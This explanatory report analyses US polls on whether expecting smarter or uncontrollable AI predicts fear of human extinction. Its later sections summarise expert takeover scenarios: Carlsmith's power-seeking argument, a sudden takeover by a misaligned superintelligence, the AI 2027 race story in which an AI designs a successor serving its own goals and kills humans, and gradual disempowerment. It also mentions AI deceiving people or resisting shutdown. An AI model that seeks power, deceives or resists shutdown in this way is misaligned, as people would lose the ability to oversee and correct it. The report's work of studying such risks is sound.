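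In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts think highly autonomous AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that others consider this an overreaction. Answers given after this briefing can show what people think after hearing the main arguments, but not what they expected beforehand.

Giving people information has mostly had small measured effects, as the longer descriptions did in the Clearer Thinking study. Kestin and Soares, like Hou and colleagues, took their second measurement in the same session as the first, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted even a week.

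## Does expecting smarter or uncontrollable AI predict fear of extinction?

People who think AI could take control away from humans are probably more likely than others to see it as a threat to humanity's survival. The evidence is weaker for people who only expect AI to become smarter than humans. Published results that directly test either link are hard to find, because pollsters usually report how many people hold each belief, not how many hold both.

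### What would count as an answer?

The simplest answer would come from comparing two conditional percentages, the share of people concerned about extinction among those who expect smarter AI and the share among everyone else. If these were 50% and 20%, then the expectation would predict the concern. The 50% alone wouldn't show this, because concern might be just as common among everyone else.

A correlation coefficient summarises the pattern in one number between −1 and 1. A positive number means people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other, and zero means there is no such tendency. It uses every level of the answers, so "somewhat likely" and "very likely" count as different answers.

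Neither measure shows whether expecting smarter or uncontrollable AI makes people fear extinction. Young people, for example, might be more likely both to expect smarter AI and to fear extinction, for unrelated reasons. A regression addresses this by comparing people who have different expectations but are similar in traits such as age, education and general opinion of AI, though it can only account for traits the survey measured.

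### What the totals allow

Suppose a share *p* of adults expect smarter AI and a share *q* are concerned about extinction. The share who hold both views can be at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and must be at least *p* + *q* − 100%, because two groups that total more than 100% must overlap. Dividing these limits by *p* gives the lowest and highest possible share of concerned people among those who expect smarter AI.

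In March 2025, 60% of YouGov's respondents said AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, and 37% were concerned about extinction. Everyone in the second group could also have been in the first, or the groups could have had no overlap, since their shares add up to only 97%. So among people who expected smarter AI, anywhere from 0% to 62% (37 ÷ 60) could have been concerned about extinction.

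The range is narrower in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, in which 63% of adults thought humans would probably lose control of AI and 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity. These add up to 116%, so at least 16% predicted both. Among those who expected a loss of control, between 25% (16 ÷ 63) and 84% (53 ÷ 63) also expected destruction.

The table shows the same calculation for two more polls. YouGov surveyed 2,177 citizens in February and March 2026 and asked about "a technology" instead of AI. Rethink Priorities conducted the other poll in April 2023.

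| Poll | Expectation | Fear | Lowest possible share with the fear among those with the expectation | Highest | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Smarter AI, 67% | Extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, 22% | 0% | 33% | 22% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | Smarter AI, 60% | Concerned about extinction, 37% | 0% | 62% | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Loss of control, 63% | AI will destroy humanity, 53% | 25% | 84% | 53% |
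| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Smarter technology, 65% | Concerned that a technology will end humanity, 41% | 9% | 63% | 41% |

The last column shows what the share would be if the two beliefs were unrelated. In every row, that share falls within the possible range, so the totals can't show whether people who expect smarter or uncontrollable AI are more or less fearful than others. If each answer in the March 2025 poll is reduced to yes or no, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to 0.63.

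Breaking the totals down by age adds little information about how many people held both views. Among people aged 30 to 44 in YouGov's March 2025 poll, 65% expected smarter AI and 42% were concerned about extinction, so at least 7% held both views. In the other three age groups, the two shares add up to less than 100%, so there may be no overlap. The minimum for the whole sample rises only from 0% to about 3%.

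Comparisons between groups weakly suggest that expecting smarter AI does little to predict fear of extinction. In March 2025, men were 11 points more likely than women to expect smarter AI, yet 36% of men and 37% of women were concerned about extinction. In the 2026 poll about technology, 74% of people who had worked in the technology industry thought a technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, nine points more than among all respondents. But 43% of them were concerned about a technology ending humanity, only two points more than among all respondents.

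If expecting smarter machines made people much more fearful, these groups should differ more in their fear. But group averages can hide a link between expectation and fear among individuals. Men who expect smarter AI could be far more worried than men who don't. Men are also generally calmer than women about most dangers, so the two effects could cancel out.

### The drop from smarter AI to extinction

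Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, then used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered. It estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten years.

In the spring of 2023, therefore, at most a third of the Americans who expected AI to surpass human intelligence (22 ÷ 67) can have thought it even moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. For extinction within ten years, the figure is at most 13%. These limits hold whatever the correlation between the two beliefs.

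Part of that drop comes from the extinction question's 50-year limit. The question about intelligence had no deadline, and someone who expects AI to surpass people in 2150 has no reason to think it will wipe them out by 2073. In the same month, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without setting a deadline, and 44% said very or somewhat likely, twice Rethink Priorities' figure for extinction within 50 years. The scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer, and some of the people who chose it would probably have chosen "somewhat likely" from YouGov's list.

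A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% might reasonably call it "slightly likely" and still think it the most important problem in the world. But the most common answer to Rethink Priorities' questions about AI extinction was "not at all likely". When people had to name the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war, the top answer.

People might also hide a fear that they think sounds foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, somewhat higher than the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Embarrassment may have lowered the 9% a little, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were.

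### Surveys that asked the same people about both

Rethink Priorities also reports simple rank correlations between answers to all its AI questions, but its written analysis focuses on regressions that control for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. These regressions predict support for a pause in AI research, support for regulation, and everyday worry about AI's negative effects. The last is the closest to fear of extinction, though it also covers many other concerns, including jobs.

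Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted everyday worry best. Believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years came next, and expecting AI to become more intelligent than people was the weakest of the three predictors. This suggests that people mostly don't find the prospect of smarter AI worrying in itself.

The regression may understate the importance of that expectation, however, because it compared people who gave the same answers about extinction and harm. Suppose a woman reads about AI's progress, concludes that it will surpass people, decides for that reason that it might wipe them out, and starts to worry. Her expectation caused her worry through her belief about extinction. A regression that holds that belief constant excludes this effect and counts only any worry that the expectation causes in other ways. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to rerun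 the regression without controlling for beliefs about extinction and harm.

The most useful recent survey on loss of control is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which studied opinion on military AI in nine countries. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each country online between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Respondents rated four statements about AI's risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the United States, the average was 5.27 for the statement that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decision-making, and 5.59 for the statement that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. The statements about unemployment and the manipulation of voters averaged 5.23 and 5.16.

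Jungherr and colleagues don't report the correlation between the statements on control and existential threats, but they do report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. It was 0.81 for the four risk statements in the American sample. If the answers to *k* questions vary by similar amounts, the average correlation between pairs of questions is α ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)α). For the six pairs here, that is 0.81 ÷ (4 − 2.43), or about 0.52.

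That is a substantial correlation for single survey questions. The correlation between the statements on control and existential threats could be well above or below the average, but it would be surprising if those two were unrelated when the four statements correlate this strongly on average. The figure is also close to the average correlation of 0.48 that Clearer Thinking found between people's concerns about 16 different dangers from AI.

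The resemblance is also a reason for caution. If fears about jobs, elections, control and survival are all correlated to about the same extent, the link between control and survival may have little to do with either and may instead reflect a general unease about AI, or a tendency to agree with survey statements. Americans' answers to four statements about AI's benefits were even more closely correlated, with an alpha of 0.88, which implies an average correlation of about 0.65. Those statements ranged from economic growth to political parties communicating better with voters, which have little in common except that they are possible benefits of AI.

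Another of the study's results may be a sign of acquiescence. Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to accept its military uses. Across the nine countries, they were instead slightly more willing, by 0.10 points on the seven-point scale for each extra point of perceived risk (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12). The researchers suggest that some people see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. But the same result would appear if some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale.

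The wording also limits what this survey can show about machines escaping control. People can feel they are losing control over their lives without expecting any AI system to disobey. The phrase "could pose existential threats" is easy to agree with, especially after the word "unchecked". That may be why Americans' average ratings were higher for existential danger than for unemployment, although people rarely mention extinction first when they describe their worries in their own words.

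If people's answers vary from day to day, however, the correlation between two questions will be lower than the correlation between the underlying opinions. The usual formula for the observed correlation multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects stable differences between people. If the true correlation were 0.6 and each question had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.3. The reliability of YouGov's questions on smarter AI and extinction is unknown because YouGov hasn't published results from asking the same people twice.

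Existing survey data could answer the question more directly. YouGov asked respondents about both smarter AI and extinction in each of its April 2023, March 2025 and spring 2026 polls, so it could publish a crosstab of the two questions for each poll. GovAI's 2018 survey data could also help, since GovAI asked the same people about both the timing and the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

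### Have the two beliefs risen and fallen together?

YouGov's polls over the past three years show how common each belief was, but not whether the same people held both. The November 2023 figure in the table is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 1,989 adults. The late 2024 figure for extinction concern is from MarketingProfs, a website for marketers that reported on a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults. The last column shows how many people expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

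| YouGov poll | Concerned about extinction | Expect smarter AI or say it exists | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 63% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | – | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 60% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | – | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 54% | 46% |

Concern about extinction fell by about ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then rose almost to its earlier level by spring 2026. The expectation of smarter AI did not rise along with it.

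The two beliefs could still be strongly linked in individuals, even though the totals moved in opposite directions. Suppose that in March 2025, 50% of those who expected smarter AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 17.5% of everyone else. Total concern would then be 37%, as YouGov found (0.60 × 50 + 0.40 × 17.5). Now suppose that over the next year, frightening news raised concern by ten points in both groups, while the share expecting smarter AI fell to 54%. Total concern would rise to 45%, again matching the poll, and people who expected smarter AI would still be more than twice as likely as others to be concerned.

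In this example, the six-point fall in expectations would by itself have lowered concern by only about two points (0.06 × 32.5). Even with the strongest link that the March 2025 totals allow, it would have lowered concern by less than four points. The share of people who expect smarter AI has changed too little to explain most of the movement in extinction concern, so YouGov's yearly totals are a poor test of whether the two are linked.

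Extinction concern has moved more closely with general pessimism about AI. Between late 2024 and June 2025, the share expecting negative effects on society rose from 34% to 47%, according to YouGov, and extinction concern rose seven points. Both then stayed about level until spring 2026, when YouGov found 46% expecting negative effects. With only four readings, this could be a coincidence, and the same news could have pushed up both. The pattern fits Rethink Priorities' finding that expected harm predicts worry better than expected intelligence does.

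### What does "concerned" mean?

In its report on the 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" in YouGov's question could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Expecting smarter AI is probably more strongly linked to concern if people are judging how probable extinction is than if they are judging how terrible it would be, since almost everyone thinks it would be terrible, whether or not they expect smarter AI.

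People who think a cause of human extinction is likely aren't always concerned about it. Between April 7 and 11, 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes. For AI, 44% called extinction likely and 46% said they were concerned. But 62% thought an act of God was likely to end the human race, while only 42% were concerned about it. At least 20% of respondents therefore thought this was likely but weren't concerned, perhaps because their religion teaches them to welcome it.

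Fewer Americans worry about AI in their daily lives than say they are concerned about it ending humanity. Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% of adults worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. A few days earlier, 46% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about AI ending humanity. The surveys had different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction rarely think about it otherwise.

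Politico's September 2026 poll asked people how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, rather than how concerned they were. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. While 17% were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore notes that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

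These answers don't establish how seeing a risk relates to other beliefs about AI. The question was about "advanced" AI, so respondents who doubt that AI will ever surpass people could have judged what such a system would do if it existed. That would weaken any correlation between expecting smarter AI and seeing a risk. Interviewing also began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, when people had unusually recent reasons to say the danger was real.

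People who see a risk don't all support a pause in AI development. In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of adults saw that much risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that a pause wouldn't work.

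The Quinnipiac University Poll used yet another wording later that month, and 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Ideally, a study of the link between expectations and fear would ask separately how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be and how often they worry about it, then report how each answer correlates with expectations.

### What else might predict fear of extinction?

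Age was the clearest predictor in 2023. In YouGov's poll of April 7 to 11, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 or over. A much larger poll a few days earlier also found a strong age effect. But in March 2025 only 27% of under-30s were concerned, compared with 42% of those aged 30 to 44, 41% of those aged 45 to 64 and 35% of those 65 or over. Each age group was small, but sampling error can't explain a 33-point fall among the youngest. The polls don't show why it happened, but ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by then, and young people, who use AI most, may have grown used to it.

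In 2023, age could have created a link between expecting smarter AI and fearing extinction, even if neither belief influenced the other. Rethink Priorities found that older adults were much more doubtful that AI would surpass people and also less likely to expect extinction. In a hypothetical population that is half young and half old, suppose 80% of the young expect smarter AI and 60% fear extinction, compared with 40% and 30% of the old. If the two beliefs are unrelated within each age group, 50% of all those who expect smarter AI would fear extinction, compared with 37.5% of the others, and the gap would come entirely from age. The age pattern was different in March 2025, so even if the same correlation appeared in both years, it might not have the same cause.

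In the April 2023 poll, one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of human extinction on the list, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. These people make up more than a fifth of the 46% who were concerned about AI. Because they were concerned about every cause, we can infer little from their answers about what they expect from AI in particular. Another 17% of respondents were not concerned about any of the nine.

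Naming a cause also makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Before listing the causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Slightly more were concerned about AI alone, although AI is only one way humanity could end. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and nuclear war again came first, with 55%. A survey could control for general fear by asking about several causes and testing whether expecting smarter AI predicts concern about AI better than it predicts concern about asteroids.

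YouGov's figures on AI use come close to such a comparison. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was almost the same in the two groups, at 70% and 69%. So a general fear of extinction doesn't fully explain users' greater concern about AI, although they were also more concerned about some other causes.

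People who say they know more about AI also seem to fear extinction more. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. AI users and people who feel well informed may be more impressed by what AI can do and more likely to expect it to surpass people, which would be consistent with a link between that expectation and fear of extinction. But they also tend to be younger, and younger people were more concerned in 2023, so age may explain some of the difference.

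Regular users are also the most optimistic about AI in general. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive impact on society, and 27% expected a negative one. If the 2023 pattern still held in 2025, frequent users were both more hopeful about AI and more worried that it would end humanity. Someone can hold both views by thinking that AI will probably do a lot of good but has some chance of ending in catastrophe. If many users think this way, general pessimism can't fully explain fear of extinction.

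Concern about AI ending humanity differed little by party in March 2025, when 38% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 35% of Republicans were concerned. A year later, in the poll about "a technology", the figures were 46% for Democrats and 37% for Republicans. By September 2026, YouGov found the parties 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are very serious, though that question covers every kind of risk. If people increasingly take their views on AI from their party, their expectations about AI may become a worse predictor of whether they are afraid.

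Distrust of AI companies could either increase fear of extinction or reduce it. Someone who thinks the companies care only about profit may expect them to ignore warning signs and build something dangerous, or may conclude that they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Both reactions appear to exist. In March 2025, 74% of respondents were concerned about the concentration of power in technology companies, twice as many as were concerned about extinction. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. A regression that measured only whether people distrust AI companies might find no effect, because the two reactions would cancel out.

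### Which belief comes first?

Even a regression that controlled for age, party, AI use and general attitudes wouldn't show that expecting smarter AI makes people afraid, because people would give the same survey answers if the fear came first or if the fear and the expectation had a common source. Someone who already finds AI sinister may be readier to believe that it will outsmart people and escape their control, because that belief explains the feeling. Someone else may pick up both beliefs at once from a film or a news report about a researcher's resignation.

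YouGov's two polls of April 2023 offer a little evidence about whether thinking about smarter AI makes people more afraid of extinction. In the poll of 20,810 adults, respondents said how likely AI was to surpass human intelligence shortly before they said how concerned they were about extinction. YouGov left out the intelligence question in its poll of 1,000 citizens. In both polls 46% were concerned, so the question doesn't seem to have made people more afraid. But other differences between the polls could have hidden an effect. The smaller poll began with questions about the end of humanity from any cause, which may have raised concern, and it let people answer that AI couldn't possibly cause it, which may have lowered concern.

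An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could show a random half of respondents examples of AI outperforming leading experts, then ask everyone whether they expect AI to surpass human intelligence and whether they fear it will cause extinction. If the examples raised the expectation but left fear unchanged, the expectation probably doesn't cause much fear, at least in the short run. If both rose, the result would be harder to interpret, because the examples might frighten people directly. Using undramatic examples, such as a mathematical proof instead of a cyberattack, would reduce that problem.

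Researchers could also question the same people several times over a year or more. If people who began to expect smarter AI between the first and second interviews were more likely than others to become afraid of extinction by the third, the expectation would probably come before the fear. If fear usually rose first, people would be basing their forecasts on their fear.

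## How do public expectations compare with the takeover scenarios experts describe?

Poll respondents can say that humans will lose control of AI without having any idea how it would happen. Researchers who warn of a takeover have to explain how, and their explanations differ. Some expect a superintelligence to overpower humanity soon after somebody builds it. Others describe rival companies and governments handing power to AI because each fears falling behind, or people slowly losing their influence without any AI system rebelling. All of these scenarios depend on more than AI becoming smarter than humans, and pollsters have asked about only some of the other premises.

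### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument that AI will take over into six claims about what will happen by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each claim, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps are true | Chance that every step so far is true |
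|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI that makes plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power than one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
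| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The AI in the first step outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands reasonably well what it could achieve by gaining power over people. It need not be a superintelligence, because it could be worse than people at many other things. Carlsmith considered the second step likely because planning is useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. His main doubt was that collections of narrower systems might do those jobs just as well.

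The third step is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Developers select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the goals behind that behaviour. A system could therefore do well in training and still have goals its makers would reject. Carlsmith gave this step a probability of only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems and companies have good reasons not to release a system they can't trust.

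A misaligned system would often have a reason to seek power, because money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. The damage required in the fourth step is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. For humanity to lose power permanently would be much worse. Carlsmith thought the world might well act before that happened, as the United States did when it cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But a cautious country or company may fall behind one that isn't, and he was pessimistic about international cooperation.

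Multiplying the six estimates gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later step, or about dangers the six steps leave out, because faster AI progress alone would raise the total to only about 8%, even if it made the first step certain.

Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high estimates for each step. He also warned that people hesitate to call any single claim nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance gets a total of 26%, but might have called the conclusion "likely" if asked about it directly.

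### A sudden takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument starts with how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's answers improve, which is more like growing a plant than designing a machine. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave in every situation.

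Training also shapes goals only indirectly. Prehistoric people who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI trained to please people. Its goals could fit its makers' wishes during training but lead it to act very differently once it had more power.

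Such an AI could harm people without hating them. People destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, even though most would prefer the orangutans to thrive. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose if an AI's goals conflicted with human survival, although they can't predict exactly how. They compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program so strong that people can be sure it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

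The takeover could be sudden because AI may not stay at a human level for long. *The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AI could also speed up its own improvement. MIRI argues that developers, who usually learn from their mistakes, wouldn't get a second chance with a superintelligence that had the wrong goals. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

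Even if the first two steps are certain, Carlsmith's original estimates give only about a 10% chance of catastrophe (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). His disagreement with MIRI is therefore mostly about whether developers can align AI and whether people could contain the failures. Carlsmith notes that a system that outperforms every individual expert might still lose to large groups of people with good technology, including other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks.

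Their conclusion also depends on how and when people build the AI. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence". Someone could accept that and still tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely if they expect governments to stop anyone from building it. Polls about the likelihood of extinction could therefore understate how many people accept the argument.

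### A race between companies and countries

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario by five writers led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research, while a Chinese rival follows about two months behind. OpenBrain's best system becomes misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty. Safety researchers find signs of the misalignment, but the evidence is inconclusive.

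In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system, which then designs a successor that serves its own goals instead of the company's. Officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and the United States and China both let AI run weapons programmes and factories because each fears the other. In 2030, the AI systems no longer need people and kill them.

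For most of the race scenario, people give the AI systems power because the systems are useful and because slowing down would let a rival catch up, so the systems don't have to take it by force. The scenario is therefore more gradual than its ending suggests. It combines a dependence on AI that many Americans already worry about with the deliberate betrayal they know from films.

In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after a leak about the misaligned system, and most of the public later supports negotiating with China. But the race continues, and confidence in AI grows with every week without a disaster. If events went this way, polls could show Americans becoming less worried as the danger increased.

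The title *AI 2027* refers to the single year Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. They also wrote a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles." AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) no longer assumes a single dominant American company and instead gives the leader two competitors only a month behind.

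In July 2026 the group published its preferred alternative, "AI 2040: Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, but *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. So even the outcome the group recommends includes a widespread loss of paid work, which many Americans fear more than a machine takeover.

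### A slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any sudden leap in AI's abilities and without AI systems working together to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need people's work. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending is equal to about 70% of it.

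If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would no longer need most people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were represented. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. People could still vote and boycott, but they would have less money and bargaining power.

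Competition would make the process hard to stop. Suppose two lenders use the same software, but one has an employee check every decision. If the checks are slow and expensive and rarely change anything, that lender will lose customers to the other. Each company's choice is reasonable, and neither decides that humanity should lose control. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist this pressure to be replaced by people who don't.

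In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off, perhaps through government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces or where society is going. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. The researchers think this loss of influence could be permanent and could eventually lead to extinction.

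In this scenario, every AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. The scenario doesn't require Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, in which misaligned systems seek power, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and notes that no single agent or event causes it. It would therefore be hard to date the loss of control, or for a poll respondent to say whether it had already happened.

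*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The assumption matters because if progress stopped while companies still needed people for a third of all work, those people could still strike, pay taxes and buy things, so they would keep some of their influence.

### Which steps have pollsters asked about?

Polls cover the beginning and end of Carlsmith's argument much better than the middle.

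| Carlsmith's step | Closest question | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI is feasible | AI will become more intelligent than people (YouGov) or able to do any intellectual task (Yahoo/YouGov) | Whether it would make plans and pursue goals |
| Strong incentives to build it | Whether people knew that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence (Public First) | Whether the incentives would outweigh caution |
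| Alignment is hard | AI may act in ways nobody fully understands (Hou and colleagues) | Whether it would have the wrong goals |
| Misaligned systems seek power | AI may act on its own to harm people (CBS News) | Whether it would do so to gain power, or by mistake |
| Humanity permanently loses power | AI too advanced for humans to control (Yahoo/YouGov) or dominating humans (Verasight) | Whether people could ever regain control |
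| This is a catastrophe | AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) or end the human race (YouGov) | Outcomes in which people survive without power |

Of Carlsmith's steps, the first has the closest match in the polling, but the same person could answer his question and the poll question differently. Someone who thinks intelligence requires feelings could answer "unlikely" to YouGov and still believe that AI will soon outperform every human strategist and scientist, which is the only ability the first step requires. Someone could also answer "likely" but doubt the first step, because they picture a brilliant machine that answers questions and never pursues a goal of its own.

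None of the national polls described above included a direct question about whether companies would have strong reasons to build AI that might be dangerous. But in the interviews and typed answers, many people complained without prompting that companies were putting profit before safety. This suggests that much of the public would easily accept the second step. Americans also consider keeping AI under human control more important than competing with China, but that doesn't show whether they expect leaders to resist the pressure to compete.

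Questions about misaligned goals are even scarcer. Hou and colleagues asked online volunteers about AI that nobody fully understands. That lack of understanding is one reason alignment might be hard, but a system can work as intended without anyone fully understanding it. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked when AI would be able to deceive people or resist being shut down, but a system able to resist shutdown might never have a reason to do so. None of these surveys covers whether developers will manage to give AI the goals they intend.

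Poll questions about AI causing harm on its own only partly cover power-seeking, because they also cover accidents, such as a driverless lorry harming people after misreading a road sign. To cover Carlsmith's fourth step, a pollster would have to ask whether AI systems will try to gain money, influence or control that nobody meant them to have.

The national polls also don't specify that the loss of control would be permanent. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI for a week and then shut down the data centres would be right to answer "likely" to Yahoo/YouGov, but wouldn't be predicting what Carlsmith, or Kulveit and colleagues, describe. Kestin and Soares used the word "permanent", but only with their Harvard audience. Other surveys may have covered some of these steps.

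*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as two separate claims, as Carlsmith does. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, so it could happen without killing anyone. Polls only about extinction don't cover the milder outcome in the gradual scenario, where people live comfortably but make no important decisions. Some Americans might not consider that outcome a catastrophe, but these polls don't measure whether they do.

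### Does the public expect what Carlsmith expects?

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, nearly the same share of adults thought AI would match people at any intellectual task as thought humans would be unable to control it. Carlsmith's estimates, by contrast, fall from a 65% chance that powerful AI becomes feasible to a 5.4% chance that humanity is permanently disempowered. Even assuming that powerful AI becomes feasible, he originally gave humanity more than a 90% chance of keeping power until 2070.

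The poll figures are shares of people, while Carlsmith's is one person's estimate. A respondent who gives AI a 95% chance of matching people and a 55% chance of escaping control can call both likely, so the poll may not show a large difference in how probable people think the two are. The poll also set no deadline, and losing control is less extreme than the permanent loss of all power that Carlsmith considered. But if "likely" means more than 50%, the 63% who expected a loss of control were much more pessimistic about it than Carlsmith was about a similar-sounding outcome, even after he revised his estimate.

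A survey could narrow the gap by asking a random half of its sample to give a percentage for each of Carlsmith's steps and the other half to give one only for the conclusion. If the first half's answers implied a much lower figure, either the direct question leads people to overlook the steps or the steps make people too cautious. Carlsmith tried to check for the second problem by rewriting his argument in three steps, and he again got about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). This is weak evidence because he already knew the result of the longer version. People who had seen neither version would provide a better test.

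### Other routes to the same answer

People can conclude that AI will escape human control without accepting the researchers' premises. They may simply assume that a smarter being always dominates a less intelligent one. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, so on that assumption, a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would decide what happens to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar comparison, but they also argue at length that the machine would have the wrong goals.

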